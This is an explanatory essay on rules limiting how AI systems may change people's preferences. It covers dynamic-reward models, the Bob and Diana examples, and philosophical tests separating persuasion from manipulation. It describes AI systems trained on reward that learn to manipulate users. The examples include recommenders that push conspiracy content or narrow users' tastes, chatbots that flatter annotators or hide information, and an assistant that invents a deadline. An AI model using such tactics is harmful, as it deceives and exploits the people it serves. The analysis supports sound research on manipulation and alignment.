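# Restricting how AI systems may influence preferences: persuasion, manipulation and the reward signal

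## Why the timing of reward evaluation leaves influence unsettled

A means restriction is a rule on how an AI system may change a person's beliefs or preferences, regardless of what they become. Such a rule might allow a chatbot to change a user's mind with evidence and argument, but forbid it to exploit the user's biases or cultivate an addiction. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, and it addresses the problem that these systems can change what people want. A recommender system, which picks the posts and videos a person sees, can do this, and so can a chatbot that someone talks to every day.

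Many such systems learn from a reward signal, a number that a training process assigns to their behaviour. The number may come from a click, a rating, or a second model that predicts what people would rate highly. Training adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible over some number of steps, called the horizon. The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a single, unchanging reward function that scores each step.

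*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant's designers must decide whether to judge its behaviour by Alice's initial, current or final preferences. The choice is harder if the assistant helped cause the change. An assistant that maximises Alice's future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to keep up the diet, because soothing her genuinely leaves her more satisfied in the end.

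Ordinary methods overlook the problem by assuming that preferences are fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two places where they do this: developers adopt a set of values as a static target, or a personalised assistant targets the user's currently inferred preferences.

### A decision process in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model to what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds a set of possible cognitive states of the person, each written θ. A cognitive state includes anything in the person that affects how they evaluate a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Under the new transition rule, an action can change θ as well as the state of the world. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can score high under one cognitive state and low under another.

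Here, a person's "reward function" in a given cognitive state means only whatever the best available learning technique would output if someone applied it to them in that state. Current techniques cannot separate preference from hunger, bias and false belief, so these also affect the output. The authors think that changes in belief should generally not count as changes in reward, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two. They doubt even more that a person's one "true" reward function is accessible, if it exists.

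In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward function determines which policies are best. Here the reward functions may disagree, and if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have, the process is "normatively ambiguous". Someone then has to choose how to score a whole history of states, cognitive states and actions. Treating the cognitive state θ as one more feature of the world, and writing a single reward function that depends on it, does not avoid this choice. It either means scoring each step by the person's cognitive state at the time, which is already one of the options, or leaves open how to score the history.

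Saying that a system influenced someone also requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the way the person's reward function would evolve under the inaction policy, in which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states than inaction would. An objective carries an influence incentive if *every* policy that is optimal for it influences the person. The definition doesn't depend on intention, so an objective that rewarded only randomness would still carry an influence incentive if random actions happened to shift people's preferences. The baseline can be hard to define, because it is unclear what "doing nothing" means for a system such as a news feed. In one of their examples, they use ordinary news as the baseline and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

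### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob has two cognitive states. In his natural state, he scores an exposure to conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at +10. An exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and in that state he scores each further exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system does nothing for a step, Bob returns to his natural state.

Each of the three timing choices gives a different objective. Initial reward scores every step with the reward function Bob had at the start. Real-time reward scores each step with his reward function when the system acts. Final reward scores the entire history with his reward function at the end. The table below shows the totals over three steps. In each row, any mixture of exposing Bob and leaving him alone scores below the better of the two policies shown.

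| Objective and Bob's starting state | Never expose him | Always expose him | Best policy |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Initial reward, natural | +30 | −300 | Never |
| Initial reward, conspiracy theorist | −300 | +300 | Always |
| Real-time reward, natural | +30 | +100 | Always |
| Final reward, natural | +30 | +300 | Always |

Under real-time reward, the first exposure scores 110 less than inaction (−100 instead of +10), and each later exposure scores 90 more (100 instead of 10). One later exposure does not make up for the initial loss, but two do, so for any horizon longer than two steps the best policy converts Bob and keeps him converted. Final reward favors exposure even with a horizon of one step. It leaves out Bob's original objection and uses only his evaluation afterward, which is +100 if he was exposed and +10 if he was not.

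Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out in his natural state, but it produces what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. If Bob then drifts back to his natural state by chance and no longer wants the content, the policy that maximizes initial reward is to expose him to it again, because his earlier preferences still determine the reward. Measuring his preferences again periodically may not help, since if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he may simply repeat that he wants to remain one. A therapy chatbot could do similar damage if it learned a client's preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, and then kept encouraging those patterns.

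Initial reward also does not always keep people as they were. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, where he comes to dislike being a poet and scores each further step at −10. The assistant keeps pushing because his initial preferences still determine its reward. Fixing the evaluation at the start removes the direct reward for changing a person, but pursuing what he first wanted may still change him.

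These objectives have rough counterparts in practice. A recommender system that learns to collect clicks over a long session comes close to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Final reward resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, in which people compare finished responses and a preference model trained on their comparisons supplies the reward. People judge a response after it has already affected them, which leaves room for flattery and for hiding information. Initial reward fits a procedure that first learns what someone wants and then optimises for it over many steps. Carroll and colleagues present these matches as approximations that rest on strong assumptions, including that the system's record of the situation reveals the cognitive state of the person giving feedback. In much chatbot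 training that person is a paid annotator, not the user, so the direct incentive is to influence the annotator.

A defender of real-time reward can reply that if the scores are right, converting Bob is right too, because he suffers once and is content ever after. This assumes that scores from different versions of Bob share a scale and can be added together. If the natural Bob knew how the scores were summed, he could raise his objection in proportion to the horizon until it outweighed everything else. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and so on without end. A second example seems to me more damaging. A person has two cognitive states. In the first, inaction scores 5 and influence 0; in the second, inaction scores 25 and influence 20. Both versions of the person prefer that the system do nothing at every step. Yet over two steps, influence followed by inaction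 yields 0 + 25 = 25, while inaction throughout yields 5 + 5 = 10. Real-time reward therefore favours moving the person into the state with higher scores, against the wishes of both versions.

### Why a shorter horizon does not help

Training systems to look just one or two steps ahead can prevent some kinds of influence, such as converting Bob, which yields a net gain only from the third step. A system with a short horizon cannot learn a strategy that takes longer to carry out, and the gains within its horizon may not offset the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result about long horizons, for deterministic cases with two reward functions and an irreversible switch. If the average real-time reward per step after the switch exceeds the best average available without it, every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. Bob's case falls outside this class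 because inaction reverses his conversion, but the rewards compare similarly, at 100 per step after conversion and 10 without it.

A misleading headline earns more reward than honest news when the user clicks, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers the reward later. A system that optimizes reward only one step ahead therefore picks clickbait. Optimizing over a longer horizon leads the system to avoid it, which was among YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon may also make slower strategies possible, such as building up addictive patterns of use, so a designer who lengthens it to remove one form of influence may introduce another.

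It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. Suppose a recommender always picks the video predicted to produce the most watch time over the whole session, and the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on the data those choices generate. Under idealised conditions, this procedure can converge on the same policy that full long-horizon training would find, even though each choice looks short-sighted.

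### One structure, two stories

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants to be nudged even at times when she will be tired and resent it.

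This is Bob's case with the nouns changed. The states, actions, transitions and scores are identical, and Carroll and colleagues draw the consequence: even if there is a correct way to treat each person, the formal structure may not reveal it. Someone who thinks that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone cannot get both results from a general objective that takes only this structure as its input. Over three steps, real-time and final reward favour influence in both cases, and initial reward favours inaction in both. (One may of course think that the trainer should leave Diana alone as well. She asked not to be bothered, and the nudge could be plain paternalism.)

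One objection is that the model leaves out too much. If something distinguishes Diana from Bob, it should appear in the description, and then the two cases would no longer be identical. The paper acknowledges that its result depends partly on an incomplete description, but replies that nobody can in practice elicit every relevant consideration from people and write it down as reward. Both points seem right, but the objection also suggests looking at the means of influence, which the model omits. It has a single action called "influence" and does not record whether Bob saw forged documents or a careful argument, or whether Diana got one friendly reminder or a stream of messages designed to shame her. No choice of when to evaluate reward takes these differences into account.

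Other papers describe the same gap. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment is defined as satisfying expressed preferences, the definition cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that get compliance by shaping what people want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers moral preferences that people give as feedback and later revise. It holds that an AI system should take account of some revisions and perhaps ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding how the change came about.

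One could instead try to forbid influence, or allow it only where every version of the person agrees. Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives, some of them of this cautious kind, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so restrictive that in many settings only inaction remains. A rule that requires unanimity leaves only inaction for both Bob and Diana, which is fine for Bob but gives Diana a personal trainer that never speaks. Tutors and therapy chatbots exist to influence people, so a ban on influence would remove much of the reason for building them.

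A means restriction seems to offer a compromise in which the tutor may change the student's mind, but only by methods that are acceptable whatever the student ends up believing. The examples of Bob and Diana make this rule attractive but don't show that it is right. Many people probably judge the two cases by their outcomes, since exercise is good for you and conspiracy theories are mostly false, and a rule about means would sometimes contradict those judgments. It would permit a system to convert Bob with true evidence of an actual conspiracy, and it could forbid a trainer from shaming Diana into excellent health.

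We don't yet know whether anyone can specify such a rule and check that a system obeys it. Training requires a score for each piece of behaviour, so the rule has to classify actual messages, including ones that the people who wrote it never imagined. It also has to work on a system that gains reward from whatever the rule misses. "Evidence and argument, but no manipulation" does not yet do this, because people still disagree about what counts as manipulation.

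## Tests for whether a message persuades or manipulates

Rational persuasion is influence through reasons and evidence that a person can examine and reject. Defining manipulation as all other influence except force and threats would include far too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer hardly any evidence of what they are like from day to day, but few people would call that manipulative. The example comes from *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), which surveys attempts at a better definition.

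Noggle distinguishes which influences are manipulative from when manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers think it is always wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb has probably done the right thing. Anyone writing a means restriction has to settle which influences are manipulative before deciding which exceptions to allow.

Manipulation is hard to distinguish from persuasion because manipulative tactics have little in common. Noggle imagines that Irving has failed to change Tonya's plans by argument, and lists ten things he might try next. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, make her feel guilty, nag her, undermine her trust in her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. Some of these tactics trick Tonya, while others leave her beliefs unchanged but make it unpleasant to refuse.

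Coercion is easier to identify because it removes every acceptable option except one. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, or offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion because the team can weigh them and decline. If she threatens their jobs, she may leave them no acceptable alternative, but they still understand what is happening and why they are giving in.

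Deception, which means causing someone to believe something false, overlaps substantially with manipulation. The political theorist Robert Goodin held that all manipulation is deceptive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, since a manipulator need not cause any false belief.

### Getting round a person's reasoning

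One test defines manipulation as influence that bypasses rational deliberation. Subliminal advertising seems to support it, since a message that made people buy a drink without any thought would plainly manipulate them, though Noggle thinks that popular accounts wildly exaggerate what such advertising can do. Taken literally, however, the test covers almost nothing. None of Irving's ten tactics shuts out Tonya's deliberation completely.

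A looser version of the test, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body work through fear and disgust and may give the viewer no new information, yet they are not obviously manipulative. The same is true of asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do.

A defender of the test can widen the idea of reason to include fitting emotions. Fear is then a rational response to lung cancer, and the picture passes the test. But someone must then decide which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question the test was supposed to answer.

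Other defenders drop the word "bypass" and look for damage to deliberation. The philosopher Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons, and uses the person's own deliberation to do so. This fits most real cases better than the model of a subliminal message does, because people usually think quite hard before doing what a manipulator wants. But "their reasons" could mean moral reasons, self-interested reasons, reasons in light of the facts or reasons in light of what the person believes. These can conflict, and the test can't settle a case until someone chooses among them.

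### Inducing a mistake

Noggle's own test, from 1996, sets a more definite standard. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of it. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago supports the test, since he manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. The test can also cover someone who says only true things. In an example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, you try to keep a friend off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes, and the friend ends up giving rare events too much attention.

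Philosophers who like this approach disagree about who sets the standard. On Noggle's version, influence is manipulative only if the influencer regards the resulting belief or emotion as faulty, so a man who sincerely spreads his own baseless panic is not manipulating anyone. Werner (2024) therefore classes it as influencer-centred in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which the belief or emotion must actually be faulty. Anne Barnhill adds that the fault must be of a kind that is typically, or in the circumstances, against the interest of the person being influenced. A checker has to know what the speaker thinks to apply Noggle's version but needs only the facts to apply Hanna's, although it may be hard to settle which emotions are appropriate.

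Nagging and emotional blackmail are the main difficulty for the view that manipulation works by inducing faulty mental states. Tonya may believe, correctly, that Irving will withdraw his friendship if she refuses his request, and she may be exactly as upset about it as she should be. None of her mental states is faulty, yet he seems to be manipulating her. Noggle replied in 2025 with a broader account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement). On this account, Tonya gives in to make the nagging stop, although she thinks she shouldn't. This plausibly explains some nagging, but giving in to a tiresome friend is sometimes sensible, and then it's hard to find the mistake.

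Susser and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends, who don't want to drink alone, parade the finest martinis in front of you. They make you want something you have reason to avoid, but they do it openly, so on their view this isn't manipulation. If you could have resisted, your friends persuaded you with bad reasons, and if you couldn't, they coerced you. Now suppose that other friends, who know you worry about your weight, post true articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. On the same view, these friends did manipulate you, even though your decision was a better one.

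### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues distinguish the two martini cases by concealment. They define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), their companion article, adds that the manipulator targets and exploits vulnerabilities in the person's decision-making. Manipulation damages a person's sense of authorship, because they thought the decision was their own and later find that someone else had steered it. This damage does not depend on whether they reasoned well.

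Many writers on AI have adopted this test. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often covert and as exploiting weaknesses in judgement.

However, some manipulation is open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several examples. In one, from Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. The tactic is obvious, but she still feels guilty and cancels. In another, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being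 drunk, without hiding his aim. She relapses and loses the promotion.

Klenk finds this second case clearly manipulative, yet it closely resembles the case of the openly paraded martinis, in which Susser and colleagues find no manipulation. One difference is that the colleague wants to ruin his rival, whereas the friends only want company. If that explains the different reactions, people may be responding to malice or harm, which neither side includes in its definition of manipulation.

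Klenk also argues against the test that manipulation must be hidden. If a car salesperson plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, this does not count as manipulation under the test, although the same conduct would count with a less alert customer. Policy built on this test could easily drift towards educating victims and away from restraining manipulators.

One reply is to count *attempts* at hidden influence. Susser and colleagues hold that a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware, so the salesperson's behaviour could be called a failed attempt. A rule about behaviour should probably be based on attempts anyway, since a system has to choose its message before anyone knows how alert the listener will be. But this doesn't help with Janice's father, who isn't trying to hide anything. Radim Belohrad has suggested that the manipulator hides their real intention, but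 this fails for similar reasons, because a teenager who nags for a new phone makes their intention obvious.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues still think that manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they do not. Janice fits neither description comfortably, because she could have gone to New York.

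### Pressure short of coercion

Guilt trips and nagging are the best evidence that manipulation belongs on a scale of force, between persuasion and coercion. In a 1986 book on informed consent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that he should take a drug. The doctor makes clear that refusing will be upsetting, and the patient, intimidated and anxious to stay on good terms, agrees. Resisting would have been awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so.

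The pressure test cannot completely define manipulation, because misdirection involves no pressure. Most of its proponents claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure. The test also needs narrowing, because an ordinary offer of overtime pay makes it costly to go home on time without being manipulative. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. He ultimately defined manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness.

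Noggle thinks philosophers should be reluctant to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, because that definition doesn't explain why the two belong together. This is less of a problem for someone writing rules for an AI system, since a rule can forbid both without explaining what they have in common.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method to bring it about, disregarding whether the method shows that person any reasons they may have for it. Janice's father may have excellent reasons for worrying about New York, but he uses guilt because it works. Klenk originally called this attitude carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he renames it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. He also applies it to people who share fake news to show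 which group they belong to. They don't care whether the news is true, and they aren't trying to make anyone believe a falsehood.

The test is very broad. Parents who get a small child to do something by whatever means works count as manipulators, even if they care a great deal about the child's reasons for doing it. Klenk accepts this, but he does not regard manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible with young children. He also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. A ban on everything he calls manipulation would therefore forbid some influence that he considers acceptable.

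A harder case is a speaker who gives good evidence only because it works. Klenk says of a typical case that the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed the person's reasons. By that standard, a salesperson who recites accurate safety figures because trials showed that they sell cars seems to be manipulating the customer, while a colleague who recites the same figures to inform the customer is not. Claudia Mills would not find this odd, because she thinks that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". But both customers heard the same true and relevant figures and were free to examine them. If a means restriction aims to protect the listener's ability to weigh reasons, it's unclear what the salesperson's customer has lost.

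### Defaults and framing

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or changing economic incentives. Clear nutrition labels are a fairly innocent example. Other nudges rely on mental shortcuts. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. An organ-donor form that makes donation the default gets many more registrations, because people tend to leave defaults alone and changing them takes effort.

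The tests give different results for that form. The default works through inertia, which is not a reason to donate, so it is manipulative on the loose version of the bypassing test. It causes no false belief and exerts very little pressure, so it probably passes the tests based on those two criteria. Susser and colleagues hold that only some nudges are manipulative, and on their account it should matter whether people can easily notice the default and what it does. On Klenk's account, officials manipulate people if they choose the default because it is effective and don't care whether it gives anyone insight, though the manipulation may be for the best.

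Defenders of nudges point out that some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to mention one number first, and so would an AI assistant. Noggle replies that just because some accidental influence is inevitable doesn't make it acceptable to use it on purpose. In his example, passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes.

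### Four messages to a smoker

Suppose an assistant, openly provided to help people stop smoking, tries four messages on a smoker. It gives her accurate mortality figures. It shows her a graphic but accurate photograph of a diseased lung, which tells her nothing new. It falsely claims that a free support programme closes to new members tonight. It praises her extraordinary willpower, though it has no evidence of this. In the table, "yes" means the message counts as manipulation.

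| Test | Figures | Image | Invented deadline | Flattery | What a checker must observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (loose version) | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | The listener's reasoning |
| Faulty mental state | No | No, if her fear fits the danger | Yes | Yes, if she believes it | The truth of the matter and the listener's response; on Noggle's version, the speaker's beliefs and aim |
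| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless she sees through it | The listener's awareness and what the speaker conceals |
| Pressure | No | No, unless it continues after she objects | Yes, mildly | No | The text and how hard the listener finds it to refuse |
| Indifference | Depends why the assistant chose it | Depends why the assistant chose it | Yes | Almost always | The speaker's aim in choosing the method |

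The bypassing test gives the strangest results. The invented deadline works largely through the smoker's reasoning, because she draws a sensible conclusion from a false premise. It bypasses her reasoning only if the hurry stops her from thinking. So under the loose version of the test, an accurate photograph counts as manipulation and the invented deadline may not. Under the literal version, none of the four messages counts as manipulation.

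The tests' results differ most for the photograph and the flattery. To conclude that the photograph passes the faulty-state test, someone has to decide how frightened a smoker should be. The result for the flattery depends largely on the smoker, who may know that assistants flatter people and enjoy it anyway.

A checker who reads only the transcript cannot complete any row. The words "closes tonight" look the same whether or not the programme has a deadline. The checker could ask the programme about the deadline, but would find it much harder to learn whether the smoker felt rushed or why the assistant picked that message. Experimenters often count cues in the text, such as false urgency, instead.

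*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, combines several of the tests in its definition of manipulation. Under this definition, a manipulator deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The study also distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If the fake deadline gets the smoker to quit and she lives ten years longer, the process has still harmed her. A restriction on the means of influence needs this distinction, although the word "deliberately" makes the definition depend on the speaker's aim again.

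Some philosophers doubt that any single test will work. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, including opacity, exploited weakness and unwanted effects, with no clear boundaries between cases. If so, a graded score would suit it better than a yes-or-no filter. Barnhill thinks that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is objectionable. A designer who took this approach could ban invented deadlines outright and debate the photograph separately.

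### What can stand in for intention

An algorithm that tests different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase purchases may well settle on something we would call manipulation if a person had chosen it deliberately. Noggle sets out the main responses. One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate anyone. One can also say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent it.

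It is doubtful that manipulation requires intention, even in people. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that the manipulator wants to get their way and is reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, and who makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to.

But dropping the intent requirement creates a problem for AI systems, which may try actions more or less at random during training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a system that did something covert and harmful once by chance would count as manipulative, although the action was closer to an accident than a strategy. They therefore look for a notion of intent that makes no claim about an AI system's mind. On their account, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.

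Two definitions of intent are meant to make it measurable. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and could expect no better result from any of them, judged by its own utility function and model of the world. Henry Ashton, drawing on criminal law, proposes that a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* sets out the same four conditions as Ashton.

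Applying either account to the smoker's assistant requires knowing whether the assistant predicted that the fake deadline would make her sign up. A language model's predictions are implicit in its internal workings, so nobody can read them directly. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal activity represents, may eventually help.

Another substitute is to ask whether training rewarded the influence. Such an incentive is easier to establish than an intention, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a language model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating novels and internet posts, without being rewarded for influencing the user.

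Klenk suggests that manipulative influence need not be intentional, only non-accidental. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, he explains a system's influence by what the system optimises for. *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* applies his test to social media and concludes that some newsfeed algorithms manipulate people, because they are not optimised to reveal users' reasons. A checker can at least examine a training objective, unlike a private thought. But if the smoker's assistant is rewarded only when someone quits, every message it has learned to send is suspect, including the mortality figures. Because the test applies to the training objective, it gives no reason to score the figures above the fake deadline. The obvious remedy is to add a reward for showing people relevant reasons, but that requires a way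 to recognise such reasons in a message.

A behavioural check can test for intent without looking inside the system. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest using this definition to measure intent. If a system keeps adapting to maintain its influence over someone, planning is a reasonable explanation. Researchers could make flattery stop working on simulated smokers, let the assistant learn from the results, and see whether it tries something else. An assistant that had merely copied flattery from its training text might keep flattering them. It would show no sign of intent on this check, although a real smoker would receive the same message from it as from an assistant that intended to influence them.

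## Tests for whether a change of preference is legitimate

A person's preferences can change over hundreds of messages, none of which is manipulative by itself. A test applied to one message at a time would miss such a change. Several writers therefore look at the whole history of a preference and ask whether the change was legitimate, meaning that it came about in an acceptable way, even if the new preference is a bad one.

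Nora Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She takes the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures. She focuses on procedure because when someone's values change, so does the standard by which they would judge the result. In daily life, people have no neutral standpoint from which to call the new values better or worse, but they can still judge how the change happened.

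### Three ways to come to love jazz

Ammann compares three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert with a jazz-loving friend, but suspects he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually appreciates the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make its members love it. Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender system leads them to watch a lot of videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed, reading books on jazz and going to concerts.

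Ammann expects most people to accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's, although both end up with the same preference. She explains the difference by how far each person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose.

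She considers Finley's case mixed. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, the company's economic incentives shaped what Finley saw, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. All of this may have weakened Finley's ability to reflect on the change and stop it, though far less than the cult weakened Elsa's.

Ammann is harsher on recommender systems in the fourth post of her series on the subject, *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, which discusses firms that can change the behaviour they are trying to predict. If such a firm steers its users' values, she counts the change as illegitimate, because the users take no active part in it and the firm's choice of what to show them makes it harder for them to change course. An AI assistant might also improve its predictions by narrowing someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

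A commenter on that post replied that most recommender systems only look for the item a user is most likely to engage with now. Any narrowing of tastes would then be a side effect, not something the system had learned to cause. The distinction matters for predicting what the system will do next, but it shouldn't matter much to Ammann's verdict on Finley, which depends on whether Finley could direct the change. A side effect can take that ability away as well as learned behavior can. Her account therefore avoids much of the difficulty about intention that arises in tests of single messages.

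It also counts against some systems that leave people's preferences as they are. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant what hobby to take up. If the assistant optimises its suggestions for the values George already has, he may never discover anything that he would have had to learn to value. A rule that only penalised changes of preference would not penalise this assistant. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that putting a value into explicit terms narrows people's attention. For instance, once a school measures education by grades, students and teachers may stop noticing intellectual curiosity.

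The two parts of Ammann's criterion can conflict. Alice was directing her own change when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food. If the assistant obeys that original request, she can no longer redirect the change, but if it obeys a later one, she could never really direct it. Children raise a different difficulty. A child whose parents send her to piano lessons may neither start the process nor be able to stop it, yet many people would consider her eventual love of music legitimate. Ammann calls her account provisional and names parenting and education as areas for testing it.

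One reader of Ammann's posts objected that some acceptable changes cannot be interrupted. Crossing a hanging bridge may be a good idea even if it is dangerous to stop in the middle. Similarly, a person might endorse a change both now and after much more learning and reflection, even though it cannot be stopped once it begins. The reader concluded that a change could be illegitimate by Ammann's standard and still be acceptable.

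Ammann agreed that this was a strong point, but doubted that each person has a single idealised self whose opinion settles the matter. There might be several, and nobody knows what any of them would accept. She also admitted that her criterion rules out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the people affected could back out. She accepted this because she thought abandoning legitimacy risked much worse outcomes. Her position is reasonable for buttons that affect everyone, but less convincing for someone like Alice, who may want help with a change that only works if she can't back out.

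### Choices a person would endorse with more information

The idealised self that Ammann distrusts has a more modest relative. Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes that a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in these conditions if she meets two requirements:

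1. Someone has presented her with all available information that is relevant to the choice.
2. She has had time to deliberate that is adequate to the difficulty of the choice.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. The conditions are only semi-ideal because they assume much less than philosophers usually do about an ideal judge. The person has the public information but not every relevant fact. She may reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions from the information, and her time is limited.

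Tarsney asks what a person in semi-ideal conditions would *endorse* for her actual self, which can differ from what she would do in those conditions. For example, someone who knows little about a medical treatment should perhaps read more before deciding. Her better-informed self would recommend this, despite having no need to read more. Under this test, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move a person from the option she would otherwise have chosen to one that she would, in semi-ideal conditions, consider worse for someone in her actual circumstances.

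He defines deception similarly, in terms of beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that a drug is safe, and would endorse 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that tends to lower her estimate to 20% or raise it to 95% is deceptive, because she ends up further from 60% than she started. A statement that tends to raise it to 80% overshoots but is not deceptive, because she ends up closer.

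None of this depends on what an AI system believes or intends, or on what is objectively good for the person. Tarsney leaves out the objective good because a system that aimed to make people believe and do the right thing might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to offset their irrational fears, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. He thinks AI systems should not treat people this way for the foreseeable future, because developers or regulators would end up promoting their own beliefs and values.

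However, Tarsney's test depends on where a statement leads, not on how it works. Suppose again that the assistant falsely tells a smoker that a support programme closes tonight. If she would endorse joining after studying the evidence, the lie isn't manipulative with respect to joining. It is still deceptive about the closing date, so a rule against both deception and manipulation would prohibit it. But the rule would allow heavy flattery that got her to join and left her with accurate beliefs. Tarsney accepts this kind of result, and objects to tests based on bypassed reasoning partly because a system might use intuition or mental shortcuts to lead people to wise choices. A rule based on his definition of manipulation would therefore not be a means restriction in the strict sense.

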